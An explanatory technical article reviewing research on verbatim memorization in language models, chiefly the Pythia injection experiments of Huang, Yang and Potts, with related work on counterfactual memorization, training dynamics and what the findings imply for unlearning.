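# Demystifying Verbatim Memorization: why unlearning often hides memorized text without removing it

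## What verbatim memorization is and how the experiments isolate it

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Given a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens that come next in the training data more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at a given step of training. To generate text, a program picks a next token, adds it to the string and repeats. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt has one fixed continuation.

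Perplexity is the usual score for how well a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Verbatim memorization is a model's output of a long sequence that exactly matches text in its training data. It matters for copyright because a model that can reproduce a work may count as a copy of it. A German and an English court gave opposite answers to that question in 2025, and American courts have not yet addressed it (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*). Memorization also matters for privacy because training data include personal details, and European law gives people a right to have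 theirs erased (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025, *Hubble*).

Retraining a large model from scratch for every deletion request would take a great deal of compute. Unlearning takes less, because it changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. How well this can work depends on how the model stores the memorized text.

### Dedicated storage or reconstruction

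Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, compare two competing hypotheses. One, the dedicated-storage hypothesis, is that particular weights or mechanisms store the memorized text. If so, it should be easy to remove the text by finding and disabling those components without changing the rest of the model.

Earlier studies found some evidence that memorization is localized in particular parts of a model. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied 442 paragraphs that a small open model, GPT-Neo 125M, recited exactly. They found that one attention head (a unit that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on) was especially involved. They also tried to erase the paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, those to which the erasure objective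 was most sensitive. This disrupted recitation more, and other text less, than adjusting every weight. Adjusting a random 0.1% did not work at all. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports that in image classifiers, a small set of neurons scattered over the layers often accounts for the memorization of a given example.

But the same work on GPT-Neo also found that memorization was spread over many layers and components, and that it was hard to remove the memorized paragraphs without changing others. So even the evidence usually cited for dedicated storage supports only a loose version of that idea.

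Under the reconstruction hypothesis, the model rebuilds the text with features it learned from general language modeling, such as grammar, stock phrases and associations between names. There may then be no separate store to delete, and damaging the features used for recitation would also damage the model's general handling of language. Huang and colleagues cite earlier findings that suggest this. Models blocked from reciting a text exactly still produce close variants, and attempts to remove memorized text by fine-tuning or pruning tend to make the model worse. But one would also expect these results if the text sat in a few dedicated weights and the removal methods were crude.

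The hypotheses differ more clearly in what they predict makes memorization easier. If recitation draws on general language ability, better models should recite more, and ordinary prose should be easier to memorize than gibberish made of the same tokens. If memorized text is instead held in a dedicated store, there is no obvious reason to expect either result. Testing these predictions requires knowing which of a model's outputs are memorized, which is hard to determine.

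### Why a match does not prove memorization

In the standard test, researchers give the model the first part of a training passage (often 32 tokens), decode greedily, and check whether the output matches the next part (often another 32). If it does, the passage counts as memorized.

Huang and colleagues give a medical counterexample, a text that only appears to have been memorized from a single exposure. AST and ALT are enzymes that doctors measure to check the liver, and their older names are abbreviated SGOT and SGPT, respectively. The prompt gives AST, its full name, and the abbreviation SGOT. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) then spells out the older name and continues with ALT, its full name, SGPT and the start of what that stands for, exactly as in a training document. The sequence occurs only once in the training data, according to the researchers' account on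 the Stanford AI Lab blog, but a checkpoint from before the model reached that document completes the prompt the same way. The names are common in medical writing, and the prompt sets the format. Huang and colleagues class this as a composition of frequent patterns, one of four kinds of text that produce this illusion.

The standard test does not check whether the model would have produced the text without having it in its training data. The output shows memorization of that text only if the model would not have.

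Testing a checkpoint from before the model trained on a passage can partly show whether the model memorized it. If the checkpoint can already complete the passage, as with the liver enzymes, that is strong evidence that the later model didn't need to memorize it. If it can't, the later model may still have learned the pattern from other text it trained on in the meantime. To rule this out, we need to compare two models with the same amount of training, only one of which trained on the passage.

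Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, had turned this into a definition. Write $A(S)$ for the model that results from training on a subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ for its accuracy in predicting the tokens of a text $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S),x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S'),x)\right]$$

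which is average accuracy on $x$ with the text in training, minus average accuracy without it. In a corpus of news articles, an old report in capital letters scored 0.65. Articles about stock options, written from a template, scored under 0.04, since a model that misses one of them learns the wording from the others. The definition is a good one, but estimating it took 400 models for each dataset, with about 112 million parameters apiece. Nobody is going to do that routinely with models of several billion parameters.

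A second difficulty is deciding what "without the text" means. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model completed exactly from their first half, deleted those passages from the training data, and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates in the data, some remained as shorter fragments, and some were predictable anyway, such as counting sequences. A stricter filter that also deleted partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%. Removing an old text from a web-scale corpus is therefore messy, so Huang and colleagues add a new one instead, which is much cleaner.

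### The injection framework

The experiments use Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps and some extra ones near the start. All the models trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code, with the data in the same order. Huang and colleagues use the versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile.

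The experiments start from a checkpoint $M_i$. Continuing training as if it had never stopped also requires the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns each batch of examples into changes to the weights. This kind of optimizer keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to scale each change. If those averages start empty, the first few batches, and any text in them, have far too much influence on the model.

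The Pythia release does not include optimizer states, as Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) mention in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Huang and colleagues approximate the missing state by training an earlier checkpoint $M_{i-t}$ for $t$ steps with a fresh optimizer and carrying the resulting averages over to $M_i$. In practice, this warm-up covers a million examples and begins at either step 0 or step 79,000. When they compare two checkpoints, they give both the same optimizer state, so at least one starts with averages from a different stage of training. They report that the choice of warm-up did not change which checkpoints memorized more.

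The experiments compare two models trained from this common starting point. The control model continues on ordinary Pile data. The treatment model gets the same data in the same order, except that an injected sequence replaces one example at fixed intervals, counted from a random offset. In the main runs, a given sequence appears once in every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. For the 160-million-parameter model, which uses batches of 128 examples, that is roughly once every 78 or 390 updates. Each run includes four to ten injected sequences, which together make up less than 0.04% of the data, so the two models train on nearly identical data.

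If the treatment model recites a sequence that the control model cannot produce, the injection is very likely the cause. The counterfactual is approximate because each comparison uses one pair of runs, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over hundreds. But the runs are short: training on a million examples takes about 3 hours on one GPU for the small model and about 16 hours for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The researchers can also independently control three things that are mixed together in ordinary training data: how good the model is (by choosing the checkpoint), what the text is, and how often it appears. Wei and colleagues likewise point out that in studies that only observe finished models, it is hard to tell whether a sentence was easy to recite because it was simple or because it was frequent. They later used the with-and-without design to train their Hubble models from scratch,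 at 1 and 8 billion parameters. Because the control and treatment models are so alike, internal states can be copied from one into the other, which Huang and colleagues do to study how recitation works inside the model.

### The injected texts

The injected sequences have to be new to the model. Huang and colleagues took 100 documents published after the Pile's cutoff date at the end of 2020 and extracted a 256-token sequence from each. The sources are Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and GitHub code in three recent programming languages (Mojo, Gleam and Carbon). All five kinds of source occur in the Pile, so the style of the texts is already familiar to the model.

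A document with a late publication date can still contain old text, as when a 2023 article quotes a speech from 1963. The researchers therefore searched the Pile for overlaps, using a tool that stores a fingerprint of the corpus in 50-character pieces. The tool never misses a true match but sometimes reports a false one, so they checked its hits against a second index. No document shares more than 50 consecutive characters (roughly a dozen tokens of English) with the Pile.

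*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization* also tests a version of each sequence with its tokens in random order. This shuffled version has the same tokens as the original but almost none of its predictable structure. If models recited texts by recognizing a few rare tokens and looking up what follows, shuffling should do little to reduce memorization, and might even increase it by producing more unusual combinations.

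### Verbatim memorization length

The standard test returns a yes or a no. Huang and colleagues want a quantity, and they define the verbatim memorization length of a sequence $x$ as follows. Take every run of 8, 16, 32 and 64 consecutive tokens in $x$ as a prompt. Drop any prompt that already contains the first 8 tokens of its own true continuation, because the model could simply copy from it. For each remaining prompt, decode 64 tokens greedily and count how many match the true text before the first error. The largest count over all prompts is the length:

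$$\ell(x) = \max_{p}\ \mathrm{match}(p)$$

A sequence of 256 tokens yields about 900 prompts. Here are four of them for an imaginary sequence, with invented numbers:

| Prompt | Matching tokens before the first error | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–8 | 5 | Yes |
| Tokens 41–72 | 23 | Yes |
| Tokens 101–164 | 17 | Yes |
| Tokens 180–195 | 30 | No, the prompt contains the start of the answer |

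If no other prompt scores higher, the verbatim memorization length is 23. If the model generates the wrong sixth token after the prompt of tokens 1–8, that prompt scores 5, even if the next twenty tokens are right.

Taking the maximum makes sense for measuring what someone could extract, since one working prompt is enough. However, the maximum length doesn't indicate how many prompts work. The measure also doesn't subtract the tokens that the control model would get right by ordinary prediction, so some of the 23 tokens may not be due to the injection.

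Exact-match scores are also somewhat fragile because they count only up to the first error. Eichin and colleagues tested Pythia sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized under the 32-token test and could not reproduce the result for around 10–20% of them, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups. A score based on the length of the match should be less affected than a pass-or-fail test, because one changed token shortens the match for a prompt but doesn't necessarily reduce the score to zero.

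### Departures from real pre-training

Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 examples, each 2,048 tokens long. To fit each run on a single GPU, Huang and colleagues shortened the examples to 256 tokens and reduced the batch size to 128 for the 160-million-parameter model and 40 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. They also kept the learning rate constant.

The experiments use much smaller batches than the original pre-training. A 256-token text would be roughly 0.01% of an original batch, which held about 2.1 million tokens, but it is 0.8% of a batch for the small model and 2.5% for the larger one. Each exposure therefore has much more influence on the update it belongs to. Huang and colleagues note that fewer tokens in a batch make memorization more likely, so memorizing a text in real pre-training probably takes more repetitions than in these runs.

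They argue that such settings should have minimal effects as long as the control and treatment models share them. That seems right for comparisons between control and treatment, and mostly right for comparisons between checkpoints of one size, but less so for comparisons across sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was also trained with smaller batches, so if it memorizes more per exposure, the batch size could be part of the reason.

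## Which texts a model memorizes, and after how many repetitions

To choose realistic injection frequencies, Huang and colleagues first estimated how often memorized texts occur in the Pile. They drew a million random 128-token sequences and found about 9,000 (0.9%) from which Pythia 6.9B reproduced at least 32 tokens verbatim after a prompt of 32 tokens or fewer. For 2,500 of these, they took a 16-token snippet from the reproduced part and counted its exact occurrences in about 10 million training examples, roughly a tenth of the corpus.

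Of the memorized sequences, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million examples, or about 20 times or more in the full corpus of about 98 million examples. The median was about 9 occurrences per million examples, or nearly 900 in the corpus. For the 160-million-parameter model the median was 40 per million, so the texts the smaller model memorized were mostly even more common. Deduplication removed duplicate documents, but not passages that recur in different documents. These counts may be somewhat too high for the full passages, since a 16-token snippet can also occur without the text around it.

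### The rare texts

The other 6% are the interesting cases, because they look like texts that the model memorized after very few exposures. Huang and colleagues went through them by hand and sorted them into four patterns:

| Pattern | Share | Why the model can produce the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The form is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the variable part | Code for reading and setting a variable that the prompt names |
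| Variation | 21% | The text is a variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A psalm from the King James Bible with numbered verses |
| Induction | 17% | The prompt starts a series or a repetition | A list of font files in sizes 12, 14, 16 and 18 |
| Composition | 8% | The prompt shows how to combine common patterns | The liver enzymes described earlier |

In the paper's examples, a checkpoint from before the model reached the text in training could already produce it or something close to it. The model probably never memorized the list of font files, but it may well have memorized the psalm from many copies that an exact search doesn't count because their formatting differs.

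Counting exact copies of a text in the training data can mislead about how much of it a model has seen. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on short pieces of a text and got them to recite all of it, although no long stretch appeared in the fine-tuning data. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated the finding that models can complete unseen text. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of the experiment's sequences without having seen any of them verbatim. The experiment altered 1.1 billion tokens of training data, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary text.

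### One exposure

Huang and colleagues also tested single exposures directly, because a text that a model memorized from one occurrence would be hard to find by searching. They started from the step-80,000 checkpoints of the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, put a new sequence into the first batch, and trained for 200 steps, measuring the verbatim memorization length every 10 steps. They did this for 16 sequences and their shuffled versions, with batches of 8, 32 and 128 examples.

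The models memorized less when batches were larger. At batch size 128, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized 12±3.7 tokens at its peak. For shuffled sequences, memorization stayed at 5±1 tokens regardless of batch or model size. Memorization peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer's running averages keep applying a gradient after the batch that produced it.

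Even 12 tokens is probably an overestimate for real pre-training, because the experiment used much smaller batches than Pythia's original training and about double the learning rate. The text was also in the first batch, which had extra influence because the optimizer was fresh. The model may have predicted some of the 12 tokens without having memorized them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model smaller than 6.9 billion parameters is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once in Pythia-style pre-training. That seems right for typical text, but an average over 16 sequences can't rule out rare exceptions.

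It is much less clear what happens in larger models. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured a subtler effect than recitation across the Pythia family. Write $\bar{Y}_c(g)$ for the average log-likelihood that checkpoint $c$ assigns to the texts in the batch from step $g$, and $\bar{Y}_c(\infty)$ for the same average over held-out texts. Their estimate of memorization is

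$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left[\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

The estimated effect of training on a batch is how much the model improved on that batch afterward, minus how much it improved on text it never trained on. This assumes that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. So training on a text can affect a model that cannot recite it, and if that effect keeps growing with model size, a much larger model might need very few exposures to memorize the text. However, larger models often train with larger batches and on more data, which works against memorization. The one-exposure experiment doesn't settle whether model size or these training differences would matter more.

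### Later checkpoints and shuffled text

If the reconstruction hypothesis is right, better models should memorize more, and ordinary prose should be easier to memorize than gibberish. To test both predictions, Huang and colleagues continued training the models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. They inserted each sequence once every 50,000 or 10,000 examples. They measured the small model after 40 occurrences and the larger one after 20, because by then the larger model was already memorizing longer stretches.

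Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of the original texts, at both model sizes and both frequencies. At the lower frequency, they also memorized more of the shuffled sequences, where guessing helps very little. This is good evidence that further pre-training makes a model better at memorizing new text, not just better at guessing ordinary prose, which would raise the score on the original texts without any extra memorization.

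Shuffled sequences were generally harder to memorize than the originals, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000. The gap narrowed with insertions every 10,000 examples, especially for the small model.

Shuffling made recall harder, which should not have happened if the model used rare tokens as a unique identifier to look up the rest of the text.

However, identifiers could still play a role. A model can predict much of an ordinary sentence but almost none of a shuffled one, so even if a rare phrase identified the shuffled text perfectly, the model would have more to store. The result does undermine the view that the main difficulty is having a distinctive cue. And if prose is easier to memorize because the model only has to store what it can't predict, then general language ability supplies part of the memorized text, as the reconstruction hypothesis says.

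Models still memorized some shuffled text, so memorization doesn't strictly require predictable structure. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on web addresses and ID codes may teach models a general way to store arbitrary strings.

Rare tokens can also matter more in other tests. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted canaries, test strings that let auditors check whether training on a text left a detectable trace. Canaries with rare tokens left the strongest trace, followed by model-generated ones and then random tokens. But this kind of privacy audit doesn't require the model to recite anything, so a text that is easy to detect may still be hard to extract.

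### Evidence from models trained from scratch

All of these injection runs were short and started from existing checkpoints. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues are a better test of full pre-training. They trained models of both sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions replaced at most 0.08% of the training tokens.

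The same number of copies generally produced less memorization in the larger corpus. This supports measuring repetition as a frequency, as Huang and colleagues do, though it doesn't show that frequency is all that matters. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models. All Hubble models used the same batch size, so this comparison avoids the batch-size problem in the Pythia comparison.

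The number of copies a model needs to memorize a text depends heavily on how memorization is tested. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss (the negative log-likelihood per token) showed significant memorization at 4 copies. Exact recitation, in which the model gets the first 50 tokens and has to produce the next 100 without an error, began to show a difference only at 16.

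A model can learn a lot about a passage before it can recite it, because exact recitation requires getting every token right. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each token right, it would recite a 100-token passage correctly only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, it would succeed 37% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is about one per 3 million examples as long as Pythia's. That is close to the Pile survey's level of one in 5 million, which is reassuring because the two methods are so different.

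Hubble therefore supports the claim that one exposure is not normally enough for a model to recite a long passage. One exposure can still have some effect, since models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on three benchmarks after seeing test questions and their answers once. One of these benchmarks, PopQA, requires the model to write out a short answer, so a single exposure can sometimes be enough for a model to recite a few words.

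Book passages that appeared only once in the training data were very hard to detect. Wei and colleagues tried four standard methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best method's score for passages from little-read books was 0.545 with one copy, 0.62 with four and 0.813 with sixteen.

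The prompt format and the length of the target text also matter. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares ordinary training with training in which models also learn to fill gaps in a text. Given the start of a passage, the gap-filling models more often recovered short or partly matching stretches, while the ordinary models more often assigned high probability to long exact continuations. A test that uses only one target length could therefore rank either kind of model as memorizing more, depending on the length chosen.

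### When the copies appear

Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of training. The final model had not retained texts that appeared only in the first quarter, while a model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than one trained on them throughout. Even for texts with 256 copies, memorization rose while copies kept appearing and decayed after they stopped.

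There are two possible reasons why models memorize text better when it is inserted late in training: they are better at memorizing by then, and they have less time to forget. The Hubble runs don't separate these effects. In the Pythia checkpoint experiment, every checkpoint gets the same number of exposures and the same amount of further training, and later checkpoints still memorize more. So models probably do get better at memorizing during training, and the decay in Hubble shows that forgetting matters too. The Pythia models might therefore forget a text they could recite after 20 or 40 exposures if they were trained for a long time without it.

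One hint in the other direction comes from *Apertus* (2025), a technical report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It suggests that texts inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens left a stronger trace than those inserted in the next 3 trillion. But these models were trained with Goldfish loss, which prevents recitation by leaving some tokens out of the training objective. Neither model recited the inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures, so they are weak evidence about timing in ordinary training.

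Eichin and colleagues studied when memorization forms during Pythia's original training. They compared memorized texts that occur more than five times in the data, memorized texts that occur up to five times, and control texts from each frequency range that the final model can't recite, with 32 texts in each of the four groups. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on the frequent memorized texts had separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on the rare ones had done so by step 1,000. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for over 80% of the tokens in memorized texts. Later training seems mostly to refine and maintain what the model has already memorized.

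For most of the rare texts, though, the early gap can't come from the model having trained on them, because a text with five randomly placed copies has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. More likely, these texts were easier to predict from the start or had near-duplicates that the exact count missed. That fits the Pile survey's explanation of rare memorized texts, even though Eichin and colleagues had filtered out repetitive text and code.

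They also studied why frequent texts need so many copies. For each part of a training update, they calculated its effect on the loss of a given text:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the gradient of the text's loss, averaged over the path of the update, and $u$ is the part of the update being measured, which training subtracts from the weights. The update makes the text more likely when the cosine is positive and less likely when it is negative. For frequent memorized texts, updates from other training data had a negative cosine for most of training, so the model kept forgetting these texts and had to relearn them from new copies. For rare memorized texts, the cosine stayed near zero, so the model could retain them without many repetitions.

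This explanation fits the forgetting in Hubble well, but it has limits. Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates at saved checkpoints and left out the optimizer's momentum. They also chose only texts that the final model could recite, so the sample excludes texts that the model memorized early and then lost.

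## How the model produces a memorized text

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so each token has a running total, called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's residual stream to predict the next token.

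An interchange intervention tests which of these internal states an output depends on. Researchers run the model on one text, save the state at some location, run the model on a second text, and overwrite the state at the same location with the saved one. In symbols, the output is

$$M_{l \leftarrow v}(x), \qquad v = \mathrm{GetVal}(M(x'),\, l)$$

where $x$ is the text the model is reading, $x'$ is the other text, and $v$ is the state that $x'$ produces at location $l$. If the prediction changes, it depended on the state that was there before.

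### Which memorized words depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested whether every token of a memorized text depends on the internal states created by the prompt, as it should if the prompt retrieved the whole text at once. They had a model generate part of the text, then replaced the residual stream at one prompt token, in one layer, with the state from a random piece of the Pile. They checked whether the model still predicted the next memorized token, and repeated this for every prompt token and every layer.

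The researchers' main example is the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which Pythia 6.9B can recite. According to the notes on their GitHub account, explanare, the model produces the whole sentence from just "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of". In the Stanford AI Lab post, where the prompt runs up to "perfectly normal" and the model adds "thank you very much", only some of the added words depend on the prompt. The word "thank" depends on it, particularly on the state at "Dursley" in layer 9. The word "much" depends only on "very" and "thank", which the model has just generated. Anyone who reads "thank you very" can guess the next word, so the model had to memorize that a "thank you" comes here, but not how the phrase ends.

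To put a number on this, let $p_l$ be the share of interventions at location $l$ after which the model still outputs the memorized token. The causal dependency score of the token at step $t$ is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_{l \in L}\, p_l$$

where $L$ contains every prompt token at every layer. Suppose there were only three locations, and the model kept the memorized token in 100%, 95% and 20% of trials. The score would be 0.8, because one of the three states matters a lot.

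The preprint prints this formula with a maximum instead of a minimum, but the minimum fits the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues state that $d_1 = 1$, because the first predicted token always depends on the last prompt token's residual stream in the last layer. Replacing that state should bring $p_l$ close to 0, which gives a score of 1 only with the minimum. With the maximum, a single irrelevant location would bring the score to 0. A second formula, which counts the locations a token depends on, has the same reversal.

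The researchers applied the test to 50 injected sequences, some of them shuffled, in the 160-million-parameter model. They give the injection frequency as one in 10 million examples, which must be a mistake, since their data for these runs held only 2 million. The share of tokens that depended on the prompt fell as the model recited more of the sequence. Tokens that didn't depend on the prompt often followed from grammar. For example, an object depended on its verb, and a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. In text without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prompt, especially on its rarer tokens.

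Huang and colleagues conclude that no single state in the prompt encodes the whole text, and that the model memorizes some tokens and fills in the others by ordinary prediction. This seems right for words like "much", but replacing one state at a time can miss backups. If "Dursley" and "Privet Drive" each identify the book, then replacing either one might change nothing, even though the model needs at least one of them. A low score therefore shows that no single prompt state is necessary, but the prompt as a whole may still matter.

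There is some evidence of such backups. Stoehr and colleagues replaced single prompt tokens with random ones and found that memorized continuations were, on average, harder to disrupt than others. But there were exceptions. In one newsletter sign-up text, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the match by 45 tokens out of 50.

### What counts as the same trigger

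Most of the dependencies ran through the middle layers, where a token's vector usually reflects its context and meaning as well as its identity. Huang and colleagues infer that abstract features trigger the recitation, such as "a character from Harry Potter", rather than particular tokens. The middle layers alone don't prove this, because the residual stream can also carry a token's identity upward unchanged. Reworded prompts are a more direct test. All the prompts below are variants of the opening that stop just before "perfectly normal":

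| Change to the prompt | What Pythia 6.9B writes next |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr Dursley" | The memorized line |
| "Oak Street" for "Privet Drive" | The memorized line |
| "Mr and Mrs Slytherin, of number twenty-one" | The memorized line |
| "The Dursley family", who are "pleased to declare" | The memorized line |
| "Weasley" for "Dursley", and "residing at four" for "of number four" | The memorized line |
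| "Weasley" for "Dursley", with the address unchanged | They are expecting their first child |
| "Kingsley" for "Dursley" | They are the parents of a baby boy |
| "glad" for "proud" | They are delighted to have a young man staying |

More than one exact string can trigger the memorized line, but similarity of meaning doesn't explain very well which strings work. Substituting "the Weasleys" triggers the line only when the address changes too, and "pleased to declare" works where "glad to say" fails. Huang and colleagues report that related substitutions work more often than random ones, but they give no rates, so it's hard to tell how strong the tendency is.

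### Transplanting states into a model that never saw the text

The first experiment shows which states matter, but not whether the model processes them with the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary language. To test this, Huang and colleagues used their pairs of control and treatment models. They gave both models a prompt that makes the treatment model recite an injected sequence, then copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model. If the control model then produces the memorized token, its own weights, which were never trained on the text, must be sufficient for the remaining steps.

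Copying states between two networks would normally produce nonsense, but these two are nearly identical. When the researchers copied the residual stream from after the last layer as a check, the control model produced the memorized output 85% of the time.

The analysis covered 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences, including shuffled ones, in the 160-million-parameter model. The control model predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly without any transplant. Huang and colleagues excluded these tokens from further analysis, but they are evidence for reconstruction because predicting them didn't require memorization. For the other tokens, transplants at a single layer could get the control model to produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four.

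The researchers then tested how much of each component's contribution the control model could supply itself. For the MLP in a given layer, they compared three transplants, all of which copied the residual stream from the layer below and the output of the layer's attention heads.

- $p_{\text{none}}$ is the success rate when the control model's MLP keeps its own input, so that it contributes only what it would have contributed anyway.
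- $p_{\text{in}}$ is the success rate when the MLP receives the treatment model's input but processes it with the control model's weights.
- $p_{\text{out}}$ is the success rate when the researchers copy the treatment model's finished MLP output.

The measure is the ratio

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

In a made-up example where $p_{\text{none}}$ is 20%, $p_{\text{in}}$ is 50% and $p_{\text{out}}$ is 70%, the treatment model's MLP would account for 50 percentage points. The control model's MLP would account for 30 of those points when given the same input, so $R$ would be 60%. The test for attention works the same way, with the two components swapped.

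For the next token alone, $R$ was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and MLPs. It was around 30% in the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, counting from 0 to 11. Huang and colleagues think these components probably store memorized information, but they note that the control model's components can partly replace even these.

Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of the model have to change during memorization. They trained the small model with only its MLPs trainable (35% of the weights), with only its attention trainable (17%), and with everything trainable. When a sequence appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the MLP-only model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable one. At one in 50,000, neither restricted model could memorize a sequence. So attention learned from general text can mostly be reused if the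 sequence appears often enough. The researchers also conclude that MLPs are strictly necessary. This is less certain, because the attention-only model had about half as many trainable weights as the MLP-only model.

### Does sharing components make a text hard to remove?

Huang and colleagues describe memorization as "fundamentally intertwined" with language modeling, meaning that the two use the same components. The transplants support this, and reuse of these components would also help explain why later checkpoints memorize more. But a high $R$ is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a few low layers store the memorized text and write it into the residual stream, and ordinary layers above turn it into words. A transplant in a higher layer would then copy a state that already contains the retrieved text, and the control model could easily produce the text from it. $R$ would be low in a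 few low layers and high elsewhere, which is roughly what the researchers found. However, wherever $R$ is below 100%, that layer's changed weights matter too, so the text probably isn't stored only in the low layers.

The model could use the same components for a memorized text and for other text, and the memorized text could still be removable. All the programs on a computer share a processor, but deleting one doesn't damage the others. These experiments don't measure whether the changes that store a text overlap with what the model needs for other text, so they don't show that removing the text must do harm.

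### Evidence for more specialized parts

The best-known candidate for a specialized component is an attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo 125M (head 2 in layer 1). It attends mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention to a token and the token's frequency. They suggest that the model might combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest, which fits the low $R$ in Pythia's low layers. However, they computed the correlation over their whole collection of paragraphs, most of which the model hadn't memorized. The head seems to pick out rare words in any text, which makes it a general component that recitation uses rather than a dedicated store. Their activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, also pointed to other components.

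Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) give another reason for caution in *Guess or Recall?*. They found that 54% of the samples in that dataset were code, where strict syntax makes the continuation easier to predict. They trained image-recognition networks on the attention weights of three Pythia models, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, to see which kinds of memorized text the networks could tell apart. The best division had three categories: text the model hadn't memorized, text it could mostly guess from the prompt, and text it had to recall. The networks' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 89% for each category, compared with 64.7% for the worst category in a previous four-category scheme.

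When the model guessed text, it relied on low layers, with direct links between repeated passages. When it recalled text, it relied on links between neighboring tokens in the highest layers, similar to the link from "very" to "much". So the low-layer head may matter mostly for text that is easy to guess.

The same study also provides some evidence against strong entanglement. Text that the model hadn't memorized relied more on the middle layers, so recall and general prediction may not need quite the same attention. Dentan and colleagues use this to explain how Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reduced memorization while preserving performance by switching off attention in the last layers. But the layer-by-layer findings come from the classifiers, not from changing the language model, and they don't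 cover MLPs.

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs* (2025) looks for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to produce a particular behavior. The circuits it identifies contain at most 5% of the model's connections. Circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, but circuits that only continue a recitation can't start one. Blocking memorization also transferred from one kind of text to another. This suggests that models have a fairly compact mechanism for recitation in general. Targeting that mechanism could be a good way to suppress all recitation, but it wouldn't help much with deleting one particular text, because many texts share it.

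### Injected and naturally memorized text

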